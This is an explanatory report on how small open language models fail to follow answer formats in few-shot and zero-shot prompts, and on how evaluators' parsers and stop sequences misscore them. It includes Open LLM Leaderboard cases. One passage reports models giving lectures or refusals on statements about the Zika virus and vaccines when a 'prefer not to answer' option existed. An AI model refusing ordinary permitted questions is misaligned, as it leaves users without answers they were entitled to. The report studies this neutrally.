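# Instruction-following failures in few-shot prompting of small open language models

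## What does a few-shot prompt ask of a model, and what counts as failing it?

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a language model a few solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved case in the same layout for the model to complete. Each solved example, an input with its answer, is called a demonstration. A 2-shot prompt has two demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none. The method came into wide use with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used few-shot prompts to have GPT-3 translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic without changing its weights. They typically fitted 10 to 100 demonstrations into a prompt, and they called the model's use of them in-context learning.

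Demonstrations also show what form the answer should take, but models do not always follow it. A program that needs a one-word answer may get a paragraph, or the right word followed by a page of invented examples. This report covers small open models. Here, "small" means fewer than about 10 billion parameters, a cutoff chosen for convenience, and "open" means that anyone can download the weights and run the model. The two properties are independent. Meta's Llama 3.3 is open but has 70 billion parameters, while the smaller versions of GPT-3, which start at 125 million parameters, were never open. Small models need less memory and computing power, so people run them on their own machines, often inside a larger program that has to read the output.

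### How a model turns a prompt into an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. These probabilities can also be used to classify text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of ending a text with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

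Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. This suits short answers, though Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* warns that long greedy outputs can become highly repetitive. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token, when the software reaches a token limit, or when the output contains a stop sequence, a string chosen by the evaluator, such as a blank line, at which the software cuts the text off. Without one of these, the model keeps generating text after it has finished the answer, because next-token prediction does not itself stop there.

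A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that both kinds only continue a sequence of tokens. For an instruction-tuned model, the sequence includes special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and the chat template specifies how to place them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral base but use different turn markers, and Hugging Face expects either model to perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

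### A news classifier

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on AG News, a standard collection of news articles in four categories. The prompt below follows their layout, with invented articles and two demonstrations.

```
Sort the news article into one of these categories: World, Sports,
Business, Science/Technology. Respond with only the category name.

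Article: The home side scored twice in the last ten minutes to win the cup final.
Category: Sports

Article: The retailer cut its profit forecast after weak holiday sales.
Category: Business

Article: Foreign ministers met in Geneva to discuss a ceasefire.
Category:
```

A base model receives exactly this text and continues it from the last colon. Researchers rarely type such prompts by hand, and often use lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the program puts the instruction before the demonstrations and, by default, adds a blank line between demonstrations and a space before each answer.

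For an instruction-tuned model, the same program can split the text into conversation turns, as lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* describes. The instruction comes first. The next user turn contains the article about the cup final and ends with "Category:", and the assistant turn after it contains only "Sports". Another pair of turns contains the retailer's forecast and "Business". The last user turn contains the ceasefire article and is followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. An evaluator can also turn off the splitting and put the entire text in one user turn. The words are the same either way, but the two labels appear as the assistant's earlier replies when the text is split, and as part of the user's message when it is not.

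### The prompt specifies the task twice

The instruction describes the answer as one of four names and nothing else, and the demonstrations show a capitalised word after "Category:". Brown and colleagues treated instructions and demonstrations as two ways to specify a task, which a prompt can use separately or together.

In the news prompt, the instruction and the demonstrations agree about the ceasefire article, but not about everything. No demonstration has the label "World", so someone who saw only the demonstrations might reasonably answer "Politics". Each label is also followed by a blank line and a new article, so a model that faithfully continued the text would write another article, which the instruction rules out.

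In an early case, Brown and colleagues used demonstrations to convey the form of the answer on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A language model that sees only the passage cannot tell that the answer must be exactly one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. The researchers rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank lines, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. With a few-shot prompt in this layout, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, against 76.2% for the plain layout with no demonstrations. The same change lowered the score of the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20%. A single demonstration in the new layout did worse than the plain layout at every model size. All of these were base models. Because layout and demonstrations changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations, but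 it does suggest that a signal about form that helps a very large model can hurt the performance of a very small one.

Correct answers in the demonstrations seem to matter less than one would think. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, five of them base models. They replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations (usually 16 of them) with random ones from the allowed set, and scores mostly fell by no more than 5 points. Using random English words instead lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. Showing the set of possible answers mattered more than matching each text to its correct answer. However, the experiment compared the probabilities of candidate labels without having the models write anything, so it cannot show whether a model would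 have produced a bare label on its own.

The clearest evidence that models can follow a pattern instead of an instruction comes from *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, in which Camassa and Shiller (2026) put the two in conflict. They told models to answer every question in a conversation with a fixed phrase, such as "USA", and inserted between 1 and 50 earlier assistant turns that answered "EU" instead. Averaged over five such instructions and all turn counts, the share of answers that followed the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest of the 13 models, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 12B, averaged 26% and had fallen to half or below by the third contradicting turn.

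None of those models is small in the sense used here, and the test is harsher than an ordinary few-shot prompt, whose author does not intend the demonstrations to contradict the instruction. Milder conflicts arise by accident, such as when the instruction lists the label "Science/Technology" but a demonstration uses "Sci/Tech". No label for a text about a new telescope can then match both.

### Five outputs

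Suppose that five models receive the news prompt. The correct answer is "World".

| Output | Right category? | Requested form? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| Business | No | Yes | Wrong answer |
| The article concerns talks between governments, so I would file it under World. | Yes | No | Format failure |
| World, then a blank line, then "Article: The airline ordered forty new jets. Category: Business" | Yes, at first | No | Format failure (run-on) |
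| Article: The home side scored twice in the last ten minutes to win the cup final. Category: Sports | No attempt | No | Off-task output (echo) |

A wrong answer has the requested form but names the wrong category. A format failure is an attempt to answer that lacks the requested form. An off-task output contains no attempt to answer. Two failures are common enough to name separately. A run-on continues past the answer, and an echo repeats the prompt, its demonstrations or its list of options.

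Real outputs do not always fit neatly into one type of failure. "I would file it under Business" is wrong in both form and content. "Politics" is a bare label and a sensible description of the article, but it is not on the list, so one evaluator might call it a wrong answer and another a format failure. An empty output fits none of the descriptions well, although "off-task" comes closest.

The run-on is an odd case because whether it appears depends on the software. With a stop sequence at the blank line, the fourth output in the table becomes identical to the first, and the evaluator marks it correct. It is also hard to call the run-on a failure by a base model, because the text so far consists of articles with categories and another article is a good prediction.

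A copied label is harder to diagnose because the output still has the requested form. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on prompts in which every demonstration had the same answer but the test question had a different one. Throughout its pre-training, OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, strongly tended to repeat the shared answer, and on a letter-counting task it was almost never right. The 32-billion-parameter version did the actual task more often on the same prompts, though not reliably. If both demonstrations in the news prompt had been about sport, a model of this kind might well have answered "Sports". An evaluator would mark that wrong and might conclude that the model cannot recognise diplomatic news, when it may only have continued a pattern. One output is not enough to tell which happened, but running the prompt again with different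 demonstrations might be.

Other researchers make similar distinctions and run into similar difficulties. *Meta-Tool* (2026), a study of small models that operate software tools, reports 722 failures, sorted by hand into format errors, empty responses, and outputs with the right format but wrong content. On Gorilla, one of its benchmarks, the paper classes every failure with five demonstrations as a format error. Yet it attributes these failures partly to the model not knowing the tools' parameters, which sounds more like a knowledge problem than a formatting one.

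### How form and ability get confused

The third output in the table is a failure for a program that needs a bare label, however good the reasoning, but a success for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can classify news. Whether it is scored as a success depends on the parser, the code that extracts an answer from the output.

Dwivedi and Soni report a large effect of this kind in a large model. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B five demonstrations and 200 news articles to classify, and their first parser extracted no category from 76% of the outputs. The model's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed articles and false assignments, here averaged over the four categories) was 0.26. A second parser failed on only 2% of the outputs, and F1 rose to 0.79. The explanation for the difference is less certain than the figures, because the sentence they print as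 a typical example of a parsing failure is longer than the 20 tokens they allowed, and their first parser, as printed, would have found the word "World" in it.

Dwivedi and Soni's small model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 score of 0.53 with no demonstrations and 0.86 with one. A single labelled article can hardly teach a model four categories of news, so the model could presumably already classify the articles, and the demonstration showed it the output format. Dwivedi and Soni interpret the result this way and are probably right, although F1 alone does not distinguish malformed outputs from wrong labels.

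Conversely, a good score does not prove that a model followed the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this on instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with no demonstrations in the prompt. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions twice, once for the correct option and once for an incorrect one. They then looked at the reading-comprehension questions each model had answered correctly when asked for the correct option. When asked for an incorrect option on these questions, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still chose the correct one 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

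Ordinary accuracy would have counted the small model's answers as successes. The format of its answers didn't matter, because the software only compared the probabilities of the four option letters. The request made almost no difference to the small model's choice, but a test can't show this if the correct option is always the one requested. Similarly, a reply of just "World" to the news prompt doesn't show that the instruction had any effect, because a model could produce it from the two demonstrations and the article alone.

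## What do small models write instead of the requested answer?

A model can give well-formed answers that have almost nothing to do with the question. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) found this in half of the 26 small open models they tested. The 26 models were popular at the end of 2023, had 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters, and included Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and the first Mistral 7B.

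The task was to judge 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Each statement appeared in five wordings, such as "Is this true?", followed by the options A (yes), B (no), C (unsure or depends) and D (prefer not to answer). The instruction was to reply with only the letter. The ten base models got eight demonstrations, and the 16 tuned models got none. Each model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and a script searched the text for a chosen letter.

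Thirteen models answered "A" almost every time. Khatun and Brown report that "yes" is correct for 5% of the statements, although their counts for each category add up to 149 of 885, or 17%. Whichever figure is right, answering "A" throughout makes no sense, because one of the wordings is "I believe the following statement is false", followed by the statement and "Do you think I am right?" A model that answers yes to both this and "Is this true?" contradicts itself.

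Khatun and Brown shuffled the options for every question to test whether these models were choosing the answer "yes" or just favouring its letter. A model choosing "yes" should still pick it under its new letter. Eight of the 13 models did not, and their answers scattered over all four options. The answers of three more scattered partly. Vicuna 7B and MPT-7B-Instruct kept choosing "yes" wherever it appeared, which was consistent but mostly wrong. "A" was still the first option after shuffling, so the test cannot separate a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the first position.

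Six other models wrote mostly text in which the script found no answer. Four of them were among the ten base models, the only ones that saw demonstrations. Of the remaining base models, three nearly always wrote "A", Open LLaMA 3B alternated between "B" and unusable text, and BLOOMZ 7B mostly wrote "A" or "D". Only Mistral 7B gave varied answers with little or no unusable text. The three that nearly always wrote "A" were apparently not copying the most common label, because in the prompt that Khatun and Brown print, five of the eight demonstrations have the answer "B" and only one has "A".

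### Right answer, wrong wrapping

The mildest deviation is a correct answer with unwanted text around it. For example, software often requests answers in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside braces. Many models wrap the JSON in a code fence, a line of three backticks before and after, used to mark code in chat messages and documentation. A strict JSON parser then rejects the whole reply.

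Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave 1,319 arithmetic word problems to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a short request for JSON and no demonstrations. Gemma 2 9B put every reply in a code fence, so none was valid JSON, although 88.4% of its answers were correct. On the same prompt, 74% of replies from Qwen 2.5 7B and 44% from Llama 3.1 8B were both correct and valid. Fencing seems to depend more on the particular model than on its size, since GPT-4o, a large proprietary model, also fenced every reply.

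Newer small models still do this. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes building a word-guessing game for Android phones with Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen3 0.6B. Most early replies had code fences, and 20–30% still had them after the prompt forbade them. Some replies began with a sentence such as "Here is your word:". Others had translated field names:

```
{"palabra": "gato", "dicas": [...]}
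```

The game required fields named "word" and "hints", but this output gave the first name in Spanish and the second in Portuguese. With Qwen3 0.6B, about 15–20% of the replies the game could read needed a parser that guessed the fields from their contents. These figures are one developer's rough tallies over five days, and the prompts shown contain no solved examples.

Demonstrations can also cause models to add unwanted text around the answer. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that operate software tools, first showed the reply format as a two-turn dialogue. The models copied the speaker label "you:" into their replies, the parser rejected them, and the researchers had to discard a full run of the experiment. The main problem seems to have been the prompt, because the label was part of the example the models were supposed to imitate. The researchers then removed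 the label from the example and changed the parser to ignore it in replies.

### An explanation where the label should be

In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a conclusion about genes follows from two premises. For example, if every member of one biological pathway belongs to a second, and a gene is in the first, then it is also in the second. Models had to answer "True" or "False", though the researchers also accepted a short sentence such as "The correct answer is True." They tested each model with no demonstrations and with four.

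The table gives the results for the seven small models in the study. Each output either followed the format, was empty, or contained some other text.

| Model | Training | Followed format, 0 demonstrations | Followed format, 4 demonstrations | Empty, 0 demonstrations | Empty, 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Base | 79% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
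| Llama 3 8B | Base | 1% | 68% | 97% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | 14% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Base | 0% | 0% | 12% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Instruction-tuned | 90% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct, trained further on medical papers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B often replied with a worked explanation, beginning with phrases like "A nice logical puzzle! Let's break it down step by step". It still did this when given four demonstrations that showed only the answers, and the share of replies in the right format fell from 14% to 1%. On a second task, in which the model also had to name the premises it used, the share fell from 64% to 1%.

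The model's accuracy on the first task with four demonstrations was 0.00. Guessing between "True" and "False" would score about 0.50, so this score is very weak evidence about the model's logic. Wysocka and colleagues counted any reply outside the format as wrong, though they acknowledge that the model may well have reached the right verdict in its explanations.

Some prose replies are refusals. Khatun and Brown print one about the Zika virus that starts "I cannot provide a direct answer to your question" and continues with a lecture on credible sources. Another declines to discuss vaccines and autism. In both cases the model could have answered D, "prefer not to answer", which Khatun and Brown had included for this purpose. They do not name the models that wrote these replies, but the tone suggests instruction-tuned models, which were given no demonstrations.

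### Repeating the prompt

Some of the outputs that Khatun and Brown print consist largely of pieces of the prompt. One comments on all four options, calling the statement false under A, true under B and C, and false under D, but never chooses one. A parser that took the first letter it found would record this output as "A". Another output repeats the instruction as its answer, starting with "The answer is: Please only supply the letter of your preferred choice" and continuing to the end of the instruction's sentence.

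A third output repeats the statement from the first demonstration, about compulsory vaccination, then the one from the second, and never reaches the question. Khatun and Brown report that the base models with unusable output typically kept producing more examples like this. These outputs contain no answer, so a stop sequence can't fix them the way it could fix the run-on in the news example.

The base model Mistral 7B failed more completely on the gene task. Wysocka and colleagues found that it repeated the prompt in 88% of cases with no demonstrations and in 69% with four. The remaining outputs were empty and none followed the format, so the drop was not an improvement.

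Yet the same Mistral 7B did best among the base models in Khatun and Brown's test. The two tests differed in several ways, and the prompt layout may matter a lot. Khatun and Brown's prompt ended with "Answer:", so only the letter was missing. In the gene prompt, each demonstration had a line beginning "The correct answer is:", but the unsolved case stopped before that line. The model had to supply the line itself, and a base model could easily write something else instead. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is a good reason not to treat repeating the prompt as a fixed trait of a model.

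Small models from 2025 repeat a different part of the prompt. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, tested 20 models on 1,777 US government forms, mostly supplied as images. Each prompt contained a schema, which is a description of the fields to fill in, and told the model to return the extracted values, "not the schema itself". There were no demonstrations. Two of the smallest models often returned the schema anyway, in whole or in part. These are shortened versions of their outputs for a laboratory's form:

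```
InternVL3.5 1B:
{"laboratory_name": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the laboratory"}}

Qwen3-VL 2B:
{"type": "object", "properties": {"laboratory_name": "Parker Diagnostic Laboratories"}}
```

InternVL3.5 1B copied the field's description and extracted nothing. Qwen3-VL 2B found the laboratory's name but put it inside the schema's surrounding structure, where the scoring software did not check. Both outputs are valid JSON, so a syntax check alone would not reveal the problem.

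Qwen3-VL 2B got 34.2% of fields right overall, but 91.5% on forms where it used the requested structure. The second figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the model mostly used the right structure when the schema was simple. The models' structural failure rate was 2–3% on flat schemas and 68–69% on schemas that define a reusable type, such as an address, in one place and refer to it in another.

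A better test was to rewrite the complicated schemas so that each definition appeared where it was used. On the same forms, Qwen3-VL 2B's score rose from 27.4% to 91.8% and InternVL3.5 1B's from 22.3% to 73.9%, so both models could already read most of the forms. Not every model under 4 billion parameters had this problem, since InternVL3.5 2B scored 85.6% on the original prompts.

A model's own earlier replies can have the same effect as demonstrations. When Oliveira kept the game's requests in one conversation, the hints became repetitive after about three rounds with Qwen3 0.6B and five to seven with Gemma 4 E2B. In the worst cases, the replies were nearly identical whatever the word was. The round counts come from about 15 sessions of manual testing, so they are only rough estimates.

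### Endless repetition and empty output

Small models sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat the same words until they reach the token limit. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, saw this when they had seven instruction-tuned models extract information from about a hundred hospital notes. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and included Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B. The researchers asked for output in JSON, XML and YAML, and they don't mention demonstrations when describing their method.

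Standard software could read 80.9% of the outputs from the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, 82.6% from those of 8 billion and 90.3% from those of 14 billion. Neveditsin and colleagues divided the failures into outputs with faulty syntax and outputs in which they could find no structured data, mostly because of endless repetition. Outputs with no structured data made up 19% of the failures at 3 to 4 billion parameters, 21% at 8 billion and 2.4% at 14 billion. For the models of up to 8 billion parameters, this was less than 4% of all outputs.

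Faulty syntax was therefore much more common than looping. In a typical case, the model wrote a blood pressure such as 128/68 without the quotation marks the format requires. A program cannot read such an output, even though its meaning is immediately clear to a person.

The models made far fewer errors overall when the prompt asked for one kind of information, such as medications, instead of everything relevant. However, the share of failures that contained no structured data rose from 2.4% to 45.5%, partly because syntax errors had become rarer. The published averages suggest that outputs with no structured data also became more common, rising from about 1% to 3% of all outputs. The narrower request therefore seems to have reduced syntax errors but not loops.

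Some models instead write nothing. In the gene study, BioMistral 7B returned an empty output every time, and the base Llama 3 8B did so in 97% of cases without demonstrations. Wysocka and colleagues attribute this to safety mechanisms in training and take it as a sign that the models lack knowledge of the subject. This seems doubtful, because Llama's empty outputs fell to 31% once the prompt had four demonstrations, which contained no information that would help with the genes in the question. BioMistral was also built from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, and a later version of that Mistral model followed the format in 90% of cases without demonstrations. An early end token or a fault in the evaluation software would explain the empty outputs at least as well.

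Models that reason at length can also run out of space before they answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models of all sizes to count identical items and reply with a single number, without demonstrations. Of the 77 models tested with reasoning both on and off, 16 exhausted their output allowance with reasoning on. Dai and Fan also found that models began to abandon the single-number format at lengths where their counts were already far off. At least on this task, models lost the format partly because they could not do the task.

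Small models can also return partly empty outputs. In the form-reading test, two models from H2O.ai returned the right structure but left many fields blank, 52% of them at 800 million parameters and 27% at 2 billion. The smaller model was about twice as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last. Barzelay and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the capacity to finish a long output. However, these two models received a template with empty values instead of a schema, so some of the blanks may be echoes of the template.

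### What has changed since 2023

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report code fences, explanations, copied labels and echoed schemas, some of them in models as recent as Gemma 4. Models released in 2024 and 2025 still repeated text endlessly in a small share of outputs.

Answering "A" to everything looks more like a weakness of the 2023 generation. Khatun and Brown found that even then, Mistral 7B and three models built on it mostly avoided it, so having 7 billion parameters did not make it inevitable. The newer studies here also describe many outputs with the right content in the wrong form, which were less common with the older models. InternVL3.5 1B is an exception, since it often returned no content at all.

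It is less clear whether small base models still write more examples instead of answering. The newer studies of structured output mostly tested instruction-tuned models and used no demonstrations, so this failure had little chance to appear. Base models are still trained only to continue text, so the behaviour probably persists.

The closest figure for a recent family tested with demonstrations comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies how well models carry out long sequences of steps. Its prompts had clear format instructions and few-shot examples, but about 10% of outputs still broke the format. The rate was higher for smaller models, and Qwen3-8B was particularly bad. The researchers traced format errors to models doing extra working inside the tags reserved for the answer. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B did much the same on the gene task when it explained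 the puzzle instead of writing "True" or "False".

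## How do evaluators detect a deviant output, and how often are they wrong?

One test can produce thousands of outputs, so evaluators usually have software mark each one right or wrong. The software cuts the text at a stop sequence or a token limit, uses a parser to find an answer in what remains, and applies a comparison rule to check that answer against the test's reference answer. A fault at any of these steps can make the software mark a correct answer wrong, and some faults can also make it accept a wrong answer.

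Each solution in GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, ends with four hash signs and the final number, such as "#### 52", so demonstrations taken from it show a model how to end its answer. Every demonstration opens with "Question:", so evaluators can use that string as a stop sequence to cut off a model that continues past its answer and starts another question.

If the token limit cuts off a calculation, the output has no final answer, and a parser cannot distinguish it from a finished reply in the wrong format.

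### Strict and lenient parsers

lm-evaluation-harness reports two scores for GSM8K. Its strict-match rule accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, while flexible-extract takes the last number anywhere in the text. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has a similar pair of rules and returns no answer if the chosen rule finds nothing. A comment in the code of Oumi, another training toolkit, notes that the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model".

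Suppose the correct answer is 52. If a model ends with "The average is 52 words per minute", the strict rule extracts nothing and the lenient rule extracts 52. If the model ends with "The average is 52, up from 47", the lenient rule extracts 47. The lenient score is usually a better measure of mathematical ability, but the strict score suits an evaluator who cares about the form of the answer.

Evaluators often try several rules in order until one finds an answer. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) checks for a number after hash signs, then one in a LaTeX box (a typesetting command that frames a result), then one after "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number. Fewer than 0.1% of outputs yielded no answer. This low rate is weak evidence that the rules extract the right number, because almost any attempt at a maths problem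 contains a number, which may not be the model's final answer.

According to *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), standard practice in multiple-choice tests is to pick a random option when the parser finds no answer. With four options, even an off-task output then has a 25% chance of counting as correct. Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with five demonstrations. When the parser found no answer, they had a second model pick the option closest in meaning to the output's last sentence. They rarely needed this fallback, but it would assign an option even to a refusal.

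### First match or last match

If an output contains several labels, the parser needs a rule for choosing one. The table applies three rules to possible replies to the news prompt, where the correct answer is "World".

| Output | Whole output must be a label | First label | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | World | World | World |
| World, then a blank line, then "Article: The airline ordered forty new jets. Category: Business" | None | World | Business |
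| It mentions Business, but the main subject is diplomacy, so World. | None | Business | World |
| World fits better than Business. | None | World | Business |
| World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology | None | World | Science/Technology |

The last-match parser fails on a run-on because it picks up the label attached to the invented article. The first-match parser can fail on a verbose answer because the model may mention a label before rejecting it. The output in the bottom row repeats the option list, and the first-match parser marks it correct only because the right category happens to come first.

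Requiring a special marker does not fully solve this. Oumi's strict rule takes the last number that follows hash signs, so if a run-on includes a complete invented solution, the invented number replaces the real one. XTuner searches only the last 300 characters, and a longer run-on can push the real answer out of range. Both are used in training to reward correct answers, and run-ons may be rarer there than in few-shot tests of base models.

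It is better to first cut the text where a new example begins, at "Article:" in the news prompt, and then take the last label. This handles the second and third rows of the table, but "World fits better than Business" still produces the label "Business".

The same marker can detect run-ons. If "Article:" appears after an answer in the uncut text, the software can record a run-on before removing it. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a discussion thread, describes a case in which the base model Mistral 7B correctly answered a reading question with "10", then left a blank line and began a new "Passage:" about a basketball team's season. The user who reported it suggested cutting the output at "Passage:".

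Software can detect an echo by searching the output for long stretches of the prompt. Short matches don't reveal an echo because every valid label already appears in the prompt, so this check cannot catch a label copied from a demonstration. In arithmetic, the input can look like an answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks such as sorting a list of numbers. Their parser checked that an extracted answer was a solution and not a copy of the input, and they report a 98.7% success rate for extraction.

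### Four measures and one example

Suppose a model classifies 100 news articles. For 60 of them it writes only a label, and 48 of those labels are right. For another 25 it writes a sentence containing a label, and 20 of those labels are right. The other 15 outputs contain no answer. A strict parser accepts only the bare labels, while a lenient one also extracts the labels from the sentences.

| Measure | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
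|---|---|---|
| Parse-failure rate (share of outputs from which the parser extracts no answer) | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy over all outputs (right answers divided by 100) | 48% | 68% |
| Accuracy over parsed outputs (right answers divided by extracted answers) | 48 of 60, or 80% | 68 of 85, or 80% |

Label fidelity, the share of outputs that match an allowed answer, whether correct or not, is 60%. It measures how often the model used the requested form, so it doesn't depend on the evaluator's choice of parser.

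The two 80% figures match only because the model was right equally often in both forms. If 10 of the 25 sentences had been right instead of 20, accuracy over parsed outputs would have stayed at 80% with the strict parser but fallen to 68% with the lenient one.

Accuracy over parsed outputs also has a selection bias, because the parsed outputs are not a random sample. The model may have failed to answer the 15 hardest articles. If it had answered every article, it could have got anywhere from 68 to 83 of the 100 right, and 80% is near the top of that range. In an extreme case, a model that answers only the ten easiest articles and gets nine right scores 90%. The bias also makes models hard to compare, since each may be scored on a different set of articles. Accuracy over all outputs avoids this bias, but it counts a missing answer as wrong, so it measures formatting and ability together.

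*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) reports that some models agreed with a human annotator's choice of evidence more closely than a second human did. The paper acknowledges that these scores cover only the cases in which the model generated its output correctly. If malformed outputs were more common on difficult cases, the comparison favours the models.

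A random fallback would distort the news example differently, by guessing one of four categories for each of the 15 empty cases. The guesses would add about four right answers on average, raising the lenient score to about 72%. They would also raise the parsed share to 100%, hiding the parse failures even though the model's outputs had not changed.

A model can also follow a format instruction more often than another model yet answer less accurately. Srivastava and colleagues asked models to put their answers in a LaTeX box, without giving demonstrations. The instruction-tuned Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, followed the instruction 97% of the time but got 36% of the arithmetic right. Qwen3 0.6B followed it 84% of the time and got 50% right. Qwen3 also wrote about 35 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be more accurate than Phi-3-mini if both wrote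 the same number of tokens.

### The colon on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of thousands of open models, run by the AI company Hugging Face. For GSM8K, it used five demonstrations and an early version of lm-evaluation-harness, whose stop sequences were "Question:", "Question" and a single colon. "Question" would have been enough to cut off an invented problem, but the colon also cut off ordinary sentences.

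In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user described a problem that asked for the average of three typing speeds. The model worked towards the correct answer, 52, but its output on the leaderboard ended at "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:" and counted as wrong. A lenient parser that takes the last number in the text would have extracted 3, which is also wrong.

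ArkaAbacus reported in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* that, without the colon, the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, and that of Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a modified version of Llama 3, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap therefore shrank from 18 points to 2. The maintainers replied that they had frozen the code so that every model faced the same conditions, and that the overall ranking should be fair. But those conditions lowered Smaug's score much more than Llama-3-70B-Instruct's.

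Both of those models are large. In *score gap between leaderboard and local running*, fzzhang reported that a 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had tuned on GSM8K, scored 40.0% on the leaderboard and 76.9% on a local computer with five demonstrations. A maintainer suspected that the local run used newer code, but nobody in the discussion confirmed the cause, so the colon is only a plausible explanation.

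The leaderboard had a similar problem with DROP, a test that requires counting or arithmetic on facts from a passage. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the problem reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100. The evaluation used a full stop as the stop sequence, which cut "12.25" to "12", and none of the models examined got any decimal answer right. When a model kept writing after its answer, the output also included the invented text up to its first full stop. DROP's score compares all the words of the output with the reference, so the extra words lowered it.

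A run-on like Mistral 7B's lowered the score even more. The scoring code did not treat the line break after "10" as a gap between words, so it joined the number to the word "Passage", did not recognise it as a number and gave the correct answer no credit. According to Hugging Face, better models tended to lose more points because they copied the demonstrations' layout and went on to write another example. Fixing the problem correctly would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

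Later problems came from the parser. The leaderboard's few-shot prompts for MATH, a collection of harder problems, showed answers that began "Final Answer: The final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct". In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a discussion started by ChuckMcSneed, the maintainers explained that the model's score was low because correct answers in any other format did not count. They told SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models had the same problem. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models with a more tolerant maths parser (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

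Such faults are easy to miss because they produce plausible low scores, and few people would question a score of 40% from a small model. A score of zero is more suspicious. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the change notes for lm-evaluation-harness, records that new parsing logic for the English part of MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, raised a score from 0 to 50%.

### How often a simple rule fails

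*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors across 15 tests and 36 instruction-tuned open models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompts included no demonstrations. Models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens but had to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. A regex (regular expression, a pattern for searching text) extracted whatever followed those words.

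To find out which outputs were right, the researchers had another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare each with the reference answer. Eleven people then labelled a random sample and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations.

The table shows parse-failure rates for models of up to 9 billion parameters on three of the tests. ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and CoQA has questions about a passage.

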